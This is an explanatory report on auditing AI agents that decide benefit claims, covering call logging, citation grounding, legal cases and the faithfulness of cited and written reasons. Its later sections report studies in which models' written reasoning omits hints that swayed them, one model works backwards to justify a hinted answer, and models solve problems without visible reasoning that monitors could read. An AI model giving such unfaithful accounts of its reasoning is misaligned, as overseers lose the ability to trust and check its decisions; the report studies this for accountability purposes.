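### Recording calls before they run

A harness can create better records if every tool call has to pass through one checkpoint. Aegis, one such checkpoint, can allow a call, block it or hold it for a person to review, and it records each outcome. Nian and colleagues report that it adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds.

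In tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had selected, but it also wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). At that rate, an office whose agents made 5,000 calls a day could expect about 60 false alarms daily, and caseworkers who had to clear them might soon start approving calls without looking. The office's rate could be higher or lower, because the harmless calls in the test were things like database queries and file reads, not benefit decisions. Success against 48 chosen attacks is also weak evidence that Aegis would stop an attacker who knows how it works and designs a new attack.

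Aegis keeps each call's result, so it would have saved the payroll date if the tool returned one. But it checks arguments before a call runs, and the date arrives in the result. For Aegis to block the refusal, the office would need to make the date of the evidence a required argument of the tool that issues refusals, so that Aegis could compare that date with the 60-day limit.

Aegis is weaker on delegation. Its records identify the session and the agent that made the tool call, but not the full chain of people and agents that led to it.

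These results show that such records are feasible, but not whether organisations keep them. The scan of six open-source projects doesn't answer that question either, because it examined their code, not logs from real runs. The scanner rated 269 of its 617 findings as critical but placed only 134 in its highest confidence category. One project, Generative Agents, simulates the daily lives of characters in a small town. Its developers had little reason to build an audit log, so its faults are a poor guide to the records of an agent that decides on benefits.

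### Working out who wrote what without a log

Sometimes only the final text survives. For example, several agents might contribute to a report on a claimant, which someone then pastes into an email without any record of which agent wrote which part. Nian and colleagues describe a method called implicit execution tracing, which hides this information in the text itself.

An LLM writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word, from a range of likely candidates. The method uses a secret key to shift these choices slightly, in a different pattern for each agent. Readers should not notice the pattern, but an auditor with the keys can test which agent's pattern best fits each short window of text and look for the points where the best match changes.

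In tests on groups of four to six agents, arranged in chains, stars and trees, the method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. When all the agents' identifiers were removed, its accuracy at the level of whole agents was between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for the other methods tested.

The lower result is hard to interpret. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time. If accuracy means the share of passages credited to the right agent, the method did no better than guessing. But the other methods scored far below chance, which suggests that the measure is stricter. Either way, missing identifiers are the problem the method is meant to solve, so an auditor shouldn't rely on it alone to decide which company's agent wrote a damaging sentence.

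The method also has to be in place before the agents write anything, and it needs control over how the model chooses its tokens, which an office that rents a model from another company normally doesn't have. Even a perfect result would only identify the author of the text. It could not recover a payroll lookup or the date of a record, and Nian and colleagues accept that it cannot check policies or repair altered logs.

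### More records than anyone can read

The trace of the housing refusal has six records, but an agent that spends hours on a task can produce thousands. FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, guidance for financial firms, warns that detailed logging creates enormous amounts of data and can raise costs significantly. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, therefore describes four tiers of logging:

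| Tier | What the organisation keeps | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Basic security events and a written reason for keeping so little | Low-stakes work that people check |
| 1 | Data sources, times, tool calls and outcomes | Moderate stakes, or testing |
| 2 | The same, plus reasons the agent writes before its tool calls | Decisions that affect customers |
| 3 | The same, plus full context and protection against tampering | High-risk or fully autonomous systems |

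Tier 1 would probably be enough to expose the stale income record if the office logged the date of the data as well as the time of the call. FINOS puts customer-facing decisions in tier 2, where the agent has to write out its reasons. This makes the log longer and the model more expensive to run. FINOS adds that some companies hide their models' internal reasoning from customers, so the written reasons may be incomplete.

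One way to deal with the volume of a trace is to collect less, and another is to make it easier to search. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) starts from the observation that reviewers rarely want to read a log from beginning to end. They usually want to know what supports a particular claim.

LEDGER runs alongside an agent and turns its trace into a graph with three layers. The bottom layer contains the original records. The middle layer contains evidence nodes, which group closely related records, such as a tool call and its result, or represent objects such as files and tables. The top layer groups these nodes into phases of work, such as inspecting data or validating a result. Labelled links connect the nodes. For example, a step can "use" a file, "produce" a table or "support" a conclusion.

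For the housing refusal, a reviewer could start from the claim that the income was too high and follow a "supports" link back to the payroll result of €2,140. One more click would open the original record, with its date. LEDGER also has a "checked by" link for verification steps. If the payroll result had no such link, the reviewer would have good reason to suspect that nobody had checked it.

But ordinary code builds only the lowest layer. An LLM decides how to group the records and which links to draw, so a missing "checked by" link could be the LLM's mistake rather than the housing agent's. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and keep a record of how LEDGER built each graph, so that a reviewer can tell the two kinds of error apart. The lowest layer can also have gaps, because LEDGER collects its data partly through hooks (points where the harness runs extra code before or after an event),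 which may miss some tool calls. LEDGER therefore also keeps a complete copy of the session transcript.

Kim and colleagues demonstrate LEDGER on two sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, one analysing air-quality data and the other changing some software. These examples show that the graphs can connect a finding to the table or test behind it, but they don't show whether the graphs help reviewers find more errors or save time. For a six-record trace, a caseworker would be better off reading the records than a graph of them.

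## Tying decisions to cited policy documents

In the trace of the housing refusal, the agent retrieved section 4.2 of the policy manual and then cited it as the reason for its draft. Many organisations use this method, called grounding. They give the model source documents and require it to base its answer on them and cite them.

### From a manual to a cited answer

Most grounded systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and puts the most relevant parts in the model's input.

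The software first splits each document into passages, or chunks. *Three Sides of Retrieval* (Chong, 2026) describes a system at the United Nations University that answers questions about staff rules, procurement and travel. The system uses passages of 512 tokens, roughly 400 words, and each overlaps the next by 64 tokens.

An embedding model then turns each passage into a list of numbers (768 of them in this system), so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts each question in the same way and looks for the closest passages. The UN University's system combines this with an ordinary keyword search, and another model ranks the results.

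Next, the harness places the best few passages in the model's input, each labeled with its source, and adds instructions. *Inject or Navigate?* (2026) gives an example for contracts. The model must answer only from the supplied provisions, cite the document and clause for every fact its answer depends on, and let an amendment override the original. If the passages use a defined term without its definition, the model must say so.

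Finally, the model writes its answer, such as "The income limit is €2,000 a month (manual, section 4.2)". It generates the citation the same way it generates the rest of the sentence. None of these steps guarantees that section 4.2 gives that limit, so a person or other software has to check.

GOV.UK Chat, a large public example, uses only government guidance and links each answer to the pages it drew on (*About GOV.UK Chat*). The British government launched it in its app on 14 May 2026 to answer questions using 80,000 pages of guidance (GDS, *GOV.UK Chat launches*, 2026).

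### What a citation needs a year later

A section number alone becomes ambiguous once the office replaces its manual. A citation that still works a year later has four parts.

| Part | In the housing case | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Document and version | Policy manual, version 7 | The reader checks the refusal against version 8 |
| Dates in force | When version 7 took effect and when it stopped applying | Nobody can tell whether it governed a decision on 2 June |
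| Exact passage | The sentences on the income limit and on the 60 days | The reader has to guess which part of a long section mattered |
| Stored copy | A file of version 7, with its hash in the log | The office has overwritten the text and can only describe it |

French tax law shows why citing a rule by number alone is not enough. Article 219 of the tax code sets the standard rate of corporate income tax, which was 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022. A citation of "article 219" could refer to any of these. In *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) asked eleven models 209 questions about the law on particular dates. Given only the current text, the models got 2.7% right, about the same as with no text. They got 98.3% right when the software searched a collection of dated versions and supplied the ones in force on the date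 in question.

The size of that gap depends partly on the test, because the researchers chose questions whose answers had changed. For all but one, the current text did not contain the right figure. Still, the test shows that models can read an old rule correctly if they receive it, and that a system holding only current texts will cite a real article in a version that does not apply.

Citations often go out of date. *NitiBench+* (2026) covers 1,670 test items from Thai court decisions made between 1949 and 2026, and 71% of them cite at least one provision that legislators have amended or repealed. A housing manual on its seventh version has presumably changed a lot too.

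*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) proposes testing whether a retrieval system, given a provision and a date, returns the text in force on that date or reports that there was none. Publication dates are a poor guide to which text was in force. If an office published version 8 of a policy in May but it took effect in July, version 7 still governed a refusal made in June. *VersionRAG* (2025) therefore indexes British legislation by the date each version took effect.

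Search by meaning is bad at choosing between versions of a policy because they are nearly identical. *LayerRAG-Bench* (Shams, 2026) uses 80 fictional company policies, each with a current and a superseded document. A search that used validity dates ranked the right document first for 90% of questions. Without those dates, it did so for 48%, about the same as choosing between the two versions at random.

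### A rule the claimant can read and contest

If a refusal letter quotes section 4.2 in full, the claimant can dispute more than her income figure, because she can see the 60-day clause that the office missed. Another claimant could argue that the section does not cover people in his position or that it conflicts with the law.

The decision letter matters because claimants rarely see any other explanation. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025), which studies California's food assistance programme, CalFresh, observes that the agency's notice to the applicant is often the only public justification for how it applied the rules.

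A citation supports a justification, but it doesn't show whether the model relied on the passage.

### Three ways a citation can fail

A reader who has the citation and the manual can find three kinds of fault without knowing anything about the model.

| Fault | What to check | The housing refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | Is there a section 4.2 in version 7? | No fault |
| The source does not support the statement | Does section 4.2 set a limit of €2,000? | No fault |
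| The citation leaves out a relevant passage | Does anything else in the manual affect the result? | The 60-day clause is missing |

AI models now seem to invent entire laws only rarely. *Place Matters* (2025) tested three models on legal questions about Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and only 0.5% of the answers cited a law that did not exist. The other errors were nonexistent section numbers in real laws, or false summaries of what the laws say.

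A faulty citation is harder to notice when the source is real but doesn't support the statement. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) asked AI research tools whether US states may deduct overpaid food assistance from a person's unemployment benefit. One answer cited provisions on child support deductions, benefit payments between states, recovering overpaid unemployment benefit and collecting food assistance debts. All four sound relevant, but none authorises the deduction.

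The housing refusal has the third fault in the table, an omission, because the letter never mentions the 60-day clause. A checker who went through the letter sentence by sentence would miss this and approve all of it.

To find this fault, the checker has to read the parts of the manual that the letter doesn't cite. The office could make this easier by having the agent list every condition in the section it cites, with the fact that satisfies each one. The agent would then have to write down the record's date for the 60-day clause, which would make the conflict visible.

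### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced for people travelling after a death in the family. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes the chatbot as saying that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare by filling in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

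In that reply, the words "bereavement fares" linked to the airline's policy page. According to the page, the policy did not apply to requests made after the journey.

Moffatt also phoned Air Canada that day, and an employee quoted a fare of about C$380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee mentioned whether a passenger could claim that fare afterwards. Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions and applied for the refund on 17 November, well inside the 90 days. The two sides exchanged emails for months. In February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and an Air Canada representative admitted that it contained "misleading words". The representative pointed to the link and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

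Moffatt took the dispute to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on that site.

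The link did not help the airline either. Rivers noted that Air Canada had not explained why its policy page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it.

Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the document containing its contract terms, but did not give the tribunal the relevant part. Rivers rejected this defence too, holding that it is not enough to assert what a contract says without producing it. A housing office that could describe version 7 of its manual but no longer had a copy would be in a similar position.

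The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. The damages appear to be C$20 too low, because two of Rivers's additions are each wrong by C$10 in the airline's favour. Readers can find these mistakes only because he listed every fare, charge and tax.

The chatbot's citation was real and led to the right page, so it would have passed a check that links work and fit the topic. Rivers could decide who was responsible without knowing why the chatbot gave that answer, and Air Canada never told him what kind of system it was. GOV.UK Chat carries a warning to users to double-check its answers. The Air Canada decision mentions no such warning, so it doesn't settle how much protection a warning would give.

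### How often citations fail in web research

Most recent measurements concern tools that search the web and write cited answers or reports.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links in reports by ten commercial systems. When a link failed, the researchers looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If they found none, the link had probably never existed; otherwise it had gone dead. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links failed, and 3% to 13% had probably never existed. Agents that run many searches for a long report invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models with a simple search function.

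The figures for invented links are estimates, because a real page that nobody archived would count as invented. Most of these systems are now old. In a separate test, Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links and let them correct their answers, which cut the share of failed links to under 1%.

A later study found fewer invented links, only 1–2% of those cited. For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 171,264 conversations that 613 people donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also sent 1,000 prompts directly to the companies' models.

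A working link may not support the statement that cites it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research questions on the web and write cited reports. Software then paired each statement with its link and fetched the page. The study checked whether the link worked, and an LLM judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it backed the statement's facts. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages backed only 39% to 77% of the statements.

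Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls two of the models could make.

| Limit on tool calls | GPT-5.4: facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6: facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Over the same range, the shares of working links and relevant pages never fell below 92%. A reader who clicked a few links to see whether they looked right would have noticed no decline. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts from different pages when they have too many to combine.

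These percentages probably overstate the problem somewhat. The software assigned a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, though the link may have been meant for only some of them. The samples may also be smaller than the paper's total of 130 research questions suggests, since success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% fit about 30 questions per model. The two models differ enough that an office should test the model it intends to use.

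Amani and colleagues looked at the reverse problem, in which a system retrieves evidence but doesn't cite it. They broke answers into claims and had an LLM compare each claim with the pages the system had retrieved. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims had support only in pages that were retrieved but not cited. A further 15–20% or more had no support in any retrieved page, and these claims were the least accurate.

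A log can show investigators which sources an AI used but did not cite in explaining a decision. If the housing agent had read a staff memo about payroll records and cited only section 4.2, someone reading the letter would not know about the memo, but could find it in a log of the model's full input.

A statement can also be based on its source and still overstate the evidence. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied how research reports lose the qualifications in the documents they cite. They took the main conclusions from reports by seven systems on four sets of questions. For each conclusion, one LLM agent searched the cited documents for support and another for limits and counter-evidence. An LLM judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5. For every system on every question set, at least 22% of conclusions scored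 3 or more, meaning they materially overstated the evidence.

The judge may be too strict, since a person who scored the same conclusions agreed with only 62% of its scores of 3 or more. But the agents hardly read their sources, which is a likely reason for the overstatement. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%, relying on search extracts for the rest.

### What this means for a closed manual

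The housing agent works from one manual, so these percentages don't apply to it directly, and some of the faults should nearly disappear. The harness can reject any citation whose label doesn't match a passage it supplied. It can also require a quotation and check that the wording matches the stored text exactly. Links can't go dead if the office keeps its own copies.

Unsupported statements will probably be less common too, since there is less text to confuse, but there is no reason to expect them to disappear. In Onweller and colleagues' test, about a fifth of the statements lacked support even with only two tool calls.

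One experiment by Singha Roy and colleagues is closer to the housing office's situation. They turned off web search, gave the two models the full text of the documents, and instructed them to keep qualifications. The share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither the documents nor the instructions alone reduced that share nearly as much. An office should therefore do both, but still expect its agent to sometimes shorten "€2,000, on evidence no older than 60 days" to "€2,000".

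Splitting the manual into passages can cause omissions before the model writes anything. If the income limit is at the end of one passage and the 60-day clause is at the start of the next, the search may return only the first. Chong tested a remedy at the UN University that matches the question to section headings and loads the whole section. Answers became more complete by 0.2 or 0.4 points on a five-point scale (the paper gives both figures) and were no less accurate. The gain was small, the test covered only eight documents, and it slightly favoured the method because the reference answers came from a version of the system that already used it. Still, loading whole sections adds little overhead and is an obvious choice for a manual with short sections.

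Retrieving a whole section doesn't help if the exception is in another one. Suppose section 9 of the manual provides that "section 4.2 does not apply to the persons listed in section 3". That sentence contains nothing about income, so a search for income rules could easily miss it. Jalocha and Michelsen (2026) built a test of such cross-references, *CRAwLeR*, from Danish and Polish legal texts. The best method they tried put the right passage among the top ten results for 55% of the Danish questions and 59% of the Polish ones. They had removed questions that an ordinary search could answer, so everyday questions would be easier, but an exception that decides a claim may be one of the passages that an ordinary search misses.

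A search can also return text that belongs to a different case. Shams tested nine models in a situation where the system supplied context from the wrong session. In 78% of these runs, the model gave a wrong answer that cited a document it had retrieved. If the housing agent mixed up two claimants' files, its letter could look equally well supported.

Studies of closed collections mostly measure whether answers are correct rather than whether they are complete. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the accuracy of the government's assistant rose from 76% to 90%, as judged by experts and automated tools. In *MARO* (2026), six reviewers blindly compared answers about Korean policy reports from an ordinary retrieval system and a more elaborate one. The elaborate system's answers were more complete and handled dates better, but the reviewers found no reliable difference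 in correctness. An office that scored only correctness would have had little reason to choose the elaborate system. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) scores completeness separately, by how many of the expected facts an answer contains.

Some automatic scores are misleading when used to find omissions. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a common score that falls the more often an answer contradicts the documents supplied. Answers based on retrieved documents scored about 0.90 with every search method tested, while answers written without any documents scored 0.98 because there was nothing to contradict.

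### Where ordinary code keeps a better record

The 60-day rule doesn't need a language model, because a few lines of code in the harness can apply it. The log entry could look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Rule | Manual version 7, section 4.2, age of evidence |
| Code version | 31 |
| Date of evidence | 2 February |
| Date of decision | 2 June |
| Age and limit | 120 days, limit 60 |
| Result | Evidence rejected |

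This entry is a better record than a citation because it contains the rule, the facts and the cause of the result. The program rejected the record because 120 is more than 60, and anyone with version 31 of the code can run it again and get the same answer. The office can also test the rule before using it, for instance on records 60 and 61 days old. If an agent cites section 4.2, a reader still has to find out whether the agent applied the whole section.

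Code also works well for checking whether a cited document is still in force. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this on 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced. They gave four models an answer citing an old standard, along with the titles, dates and summaries of the old standard and its replacement. Some tests also included a line from a table of replacements. When the table was correct, a simple lookup caught every outdated citation with no false alarms, and the models did about as well.

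The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the table, so that it wrongly listed 24 old standards as in force. The lookup now missed all 24. The models could have caught the errors using the documents they were given, but they mostly followed the table.

| Model | Caught without the table | Caught with the incomplete table |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
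| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

An office that adds an LLM to catch gaps in its list of manual versions may therefore gain very little. Warning the models that the table was incomplete restored most of the catches for three of them, but also brought back false alarms. It would be better to have someone keep the list complete and let code read it.

Code that applies a policy manual is only as good as the translation from the manual. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an error LLMs made when translating Australian-style numbered clauses into formal logic. One clause allowed a company to close a complaint if it had complied with certain other clauses. The LLMs created a condition for that compliance but never connected it to their translations of the other clauses, so the condition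 could never be met and the rule had no effect. A person who knows the manual has to check each rule.

Many rules also depend on judgement, or on facts that somebody has to extract from documents. *PolicyGuard* (2026) breaks an organisation's policy into simple facts, looks for evidence of each fact in a contract, and applies logical rules to the results. The paper compares this with giving models the relevant paragraphs and asking them to find breaches, an approach that produced many false alarms on five confidentiality agreements. In the housing office, a model could read the date from a scanned payslip and code could apply the 60-day limit. A caseworker would still have to decide whether a claimant had a good reason for sending her evidence late.

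The claimant still needs the citation, because she can't contest code she has never seen. The log should link the version of the code to the version of the manual. If version 8 of the manual extended the limit to 90 days and nobody updated the code, the office would quote one rule to claimants and apply another.

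## Whether the recorded reasons are the ones that produced the decision

When ordinary code rejects an old payroll record, the log entry records the cause. When an LLM drafts a refusal of a claim and cites section 4.2, the log contains only a reason the model wrote. The model may have refused the claim for that reason or for another that nobody recorded.

A stated reason or citation is faithful if it reflects what produced the output. It can be true without being faithful, as in the case of the mixed-up files. The housing agent records both citations of the manual and explanations in its own words. Researchers have tested the faithfulness of each kind.

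### When a citation is faithful

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, define a faithful citation partly by its cause. Suppose a model has a set of documents A in its input, writes a statement s, and cites document aⱼ for it. The citation is faithful if three conditions hold:

- aⱼ ∈ A, meaning that the document was in the model's input
- aⱼ supports s
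- aⱼ causally affected s

A reader can check the first condition with a log of the model's input, and the second, citation support, with the manual. The third is much harder to check because the text can look the same whether or not the condition holds. If a document in the input states that the capital of Germany is Berlin, the model might answer "Berlin" because of that document, or it might produce the answer from its training and then cite the document because it matches. Wallat and colleagues call the second process post-rationalisation.

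The housing agent is less likely to post-rationalise an income limit, because a model probably won't have learned the figures in one office's manual during training. If the agent writes "€2,000", it almost certainly took the number from its input. But this makes the citation faithful only for the statement about the limit. The agent could take the limit from section 4.2 and still refuse the claim because of a note in its memory.

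Rules that require judgement carry more risk. An agent deciding whether a claimant had a good reason for sending evidence late could reach a view from patterns in its training data, then cite whichever paragraph supports it.

### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write cited answers. They gave it real questions from the public, each with five Wikipedia passages. They took a short phrase for which the model had cited one passage, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different passage, and asked the question again. The phrase alone does not support the answer, so a model that cites the altered passage is probably matching words.

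The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the phrase was added to a random passage. The share rose to 55% for passages the model had already cited for something else, and to 57% for passages it had judged relevant but not cited.

The paper describes up to 57% of citations as post-rationalised, which this result does not fully support. Command R+ can attach several citations to one phrase, so in some cases it may have kept the right citation and added the wrong one. The percentages also cover only the 63–70% of cases in which the researchers could find the original statement in the new answer.

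In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test in September 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered passage could gain a citation only if the original passage lost it.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers copied the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in its input.

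Khan and Bhuyan also added a control that the earlier study lacked. They compared how often the model cited a passage with the planted words and without them:

Attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | words not planted)

In their main test, the researchers planted the words in a supplied passage that the model had not cited for the statement. The second term is then zero by design, because removing the planted words restores the original input and the researchers had set the model to give the same output for the same input.

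The control matters more when the altered passage is one the answer already cites for a different sentence. If you count any citation of that passage in the answer, the model appears to follow the planted words 79–90% of the time. But without the planted words it cites the passage 100% of the time, because the researchers chose a passage the answer already cited. Subtracting that baseline gives a negative rate on all four question sets, so the high raw figure is no evidence of post-rationalisation.

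The main test gave these results:

| Questions | Source of the passages | Citations that moved | Attributable rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 14.0% | 10.4–17.8% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 9.1% | 6.2–12.0% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 14.8% | 11.8–18.2% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 25 of 864 | 2.9% | 1.8–3.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan put the rate for Wikipedia at roughly one citation in seven. The three rows total 145 of 1,123, closer to one in eight. The same model with the same instructions did about five times better on RAGTruth than on HAGRID, so a housing office could not use any of these rates as an estimate for its own manual.

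### Why training on correct answers did not help

Developers now train many search agents by rewarding them when software confirms their final answer is right. Khan and Bhuyan tested three such agents, all built from the same Qwen model, to see whether this also improved their citations. Two, Search-R1 and ReSearch, were statistically indistinguishable from the original model. The third, R-Search, was 3 percentage points worse on RAGTruth.

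The study could reliably detect a change of about 7 points, so it might have missed a smaller improvement. It also gave the agents fixed passages, whereas they normally search for their own. Still, the result makes sense, because the reward depends on the answer and a wrong citation doesn't reduce it. If a supplier tells the housing office that its agent reaches the right decision 98% of the time, the office still doesn't know whether the agent's citations are faithful.

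Models with 7 billion parameters are small compared with the leading commercial ones, which may cite either more faithfully or less faithfully. The higher figures for the much larger Command R+ don't show which is true, because the two studies counted differently.

It is also debatable whether a moved citation is always unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan had told the model to answer only from the passages, and once they planted words from the answer in the cartoon summary, citing it could count as following instructions. They did not check by hand how often this reading fits. It seems strained in the Joker example, where the planted words don't finish a sentence.

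### How a model decides to cite

Planting tests are done from outside the model. In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (June 2026), van Dort and Heuss examined the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model. They gave it each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, one location at a time, and measured how much more the model favoured opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence with a full stop after each change.

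They scored each location by how much of the difference between the two runs it restored:

Score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term is the model's preference for the bracket over the full stop. A score of 0 means copying the values changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the behaviour seen with the relevant document.

The model was given the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and asked for the capital of Uganda. Its early layers matched the two appearances of "Uganda". Changing the internal values at that word in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that one process may produce the answer while a parallel one determines whether the model cites the document.

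This would explain why planted words can move a citation without changing the answer. But the irrelevant documents were about different subjects, so matching names was enough to tell them from the relevant ones. A document about Uganda that didn't mention its capital would have been a harder test. Van Dort and Heuss also studied only one model, on short factual questions with a single document, and did not trace how the model produced its answers. The mechanism is therefore plausible, but nobody has yet shown that larger models use it.

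### When the model writes its reasons

An LLM writes one token at a time, and each token can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones. An agent's written reasons could therefore have influenced its decision only if it wrote them before making the decision.

| Recorded reason | When the model writes it | Whether it could have affected the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Visible reasoning | Before the answer | Yes, though the answer may not depend on it |
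| Rationale field | In the same output as the decision | Only if the field comes before the decision |
| Later explanation | After someone asks for it | No |

Suppose the tool that issues refusals has one field for the decision and another for the reason. If the agent fills in "refuse" first, the reason it writes next cannot have caused the refusal. The office can easily put the reason field first. The written reason could then influence the decision, though the new order doesn't guarantee that it will.

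*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the ideal for the reasoning a model writes before its answer, known as its chain of thought. The reasoning is faithful if the prompt affects the answer through it, and unfaithful if the prompt affects the answer directly.

In the housing case, P contains section 4.2 and the payroll result, C might be "€2,140 is above €2,000, so the claim fails", and A is the refusal. If someone changed C to "€1,640 is below €2,000" and the model still refused the claim, the original sentence probably did little to cause the refusal.

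An account can faithfully describe bad reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) want the written steps to matter to the conclusion, the conclusion to depend on them, and the account to include every critical cause. They would also like the steps to be logically and legally sound, but accept that an account can be accurate when they are not. If the housing agent had written "the record is from February, but I will use it because nothing newer is available", its record would have been excellent even though its reasoning was wrong.

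### Hints that models used but did not mention

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether models that reason before answering mention everything that influences their answers. According to Barez and colleagues, the researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt and checked whether the models' reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%, although the models would often have answered differently without the suggestion.

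Barez and colleagues also describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation that ended in 4, but researchers who examined its internal workings found that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. A person who read only the calculation would have thought that it produced the answer.

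Written reasoning can also contain a mistake that doesn't affect the answer. In one of the paper's examples, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. An auditor who relied on the written steps would wrongly expect the answer to be incorrect.

The hint results are early evidence from models that have since been replaced. Barez and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. For instance, a model might use a hint only to confirm an answer and leave it out as unimportant. Planted hints are also artificial, but in *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found unfaithful reasoning in ordinary conversations without planted hints.

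### Easy decisions need no written reasoning

A model's written reasoning is more likely to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found this, and another that found models can keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise links how much the written reasoning affects the answer to how difficult the task is.

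This is a problem for the housing office, because comparing €2,140 with €2,000 is easy enough for the model to do without writing anything down. Its written reasoning about section 4.2 may therefore have played no part in the decision. The model would be more likely to rely on its written reasoning for a complicated claim with several earners and irregular hours.

Models can do a growing range of tasks without written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this with mathematics problems. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had previously tested could solve problems that would take more than about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, but few benefit decisions would take a trained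 caseworker 40 minutes of pure calculation.

### How much visible reasoning now reveals

Most recent research in this area is about whether a monitor, usually another LLM, can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. This is a narrower question than whether the reasoning explains a particular decision, but reasoning that omits the real cause is of little use for either purpose.

Earlier results were encouraging. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring a model's reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, and took this as a sign that the models might be unable to hide things in it.

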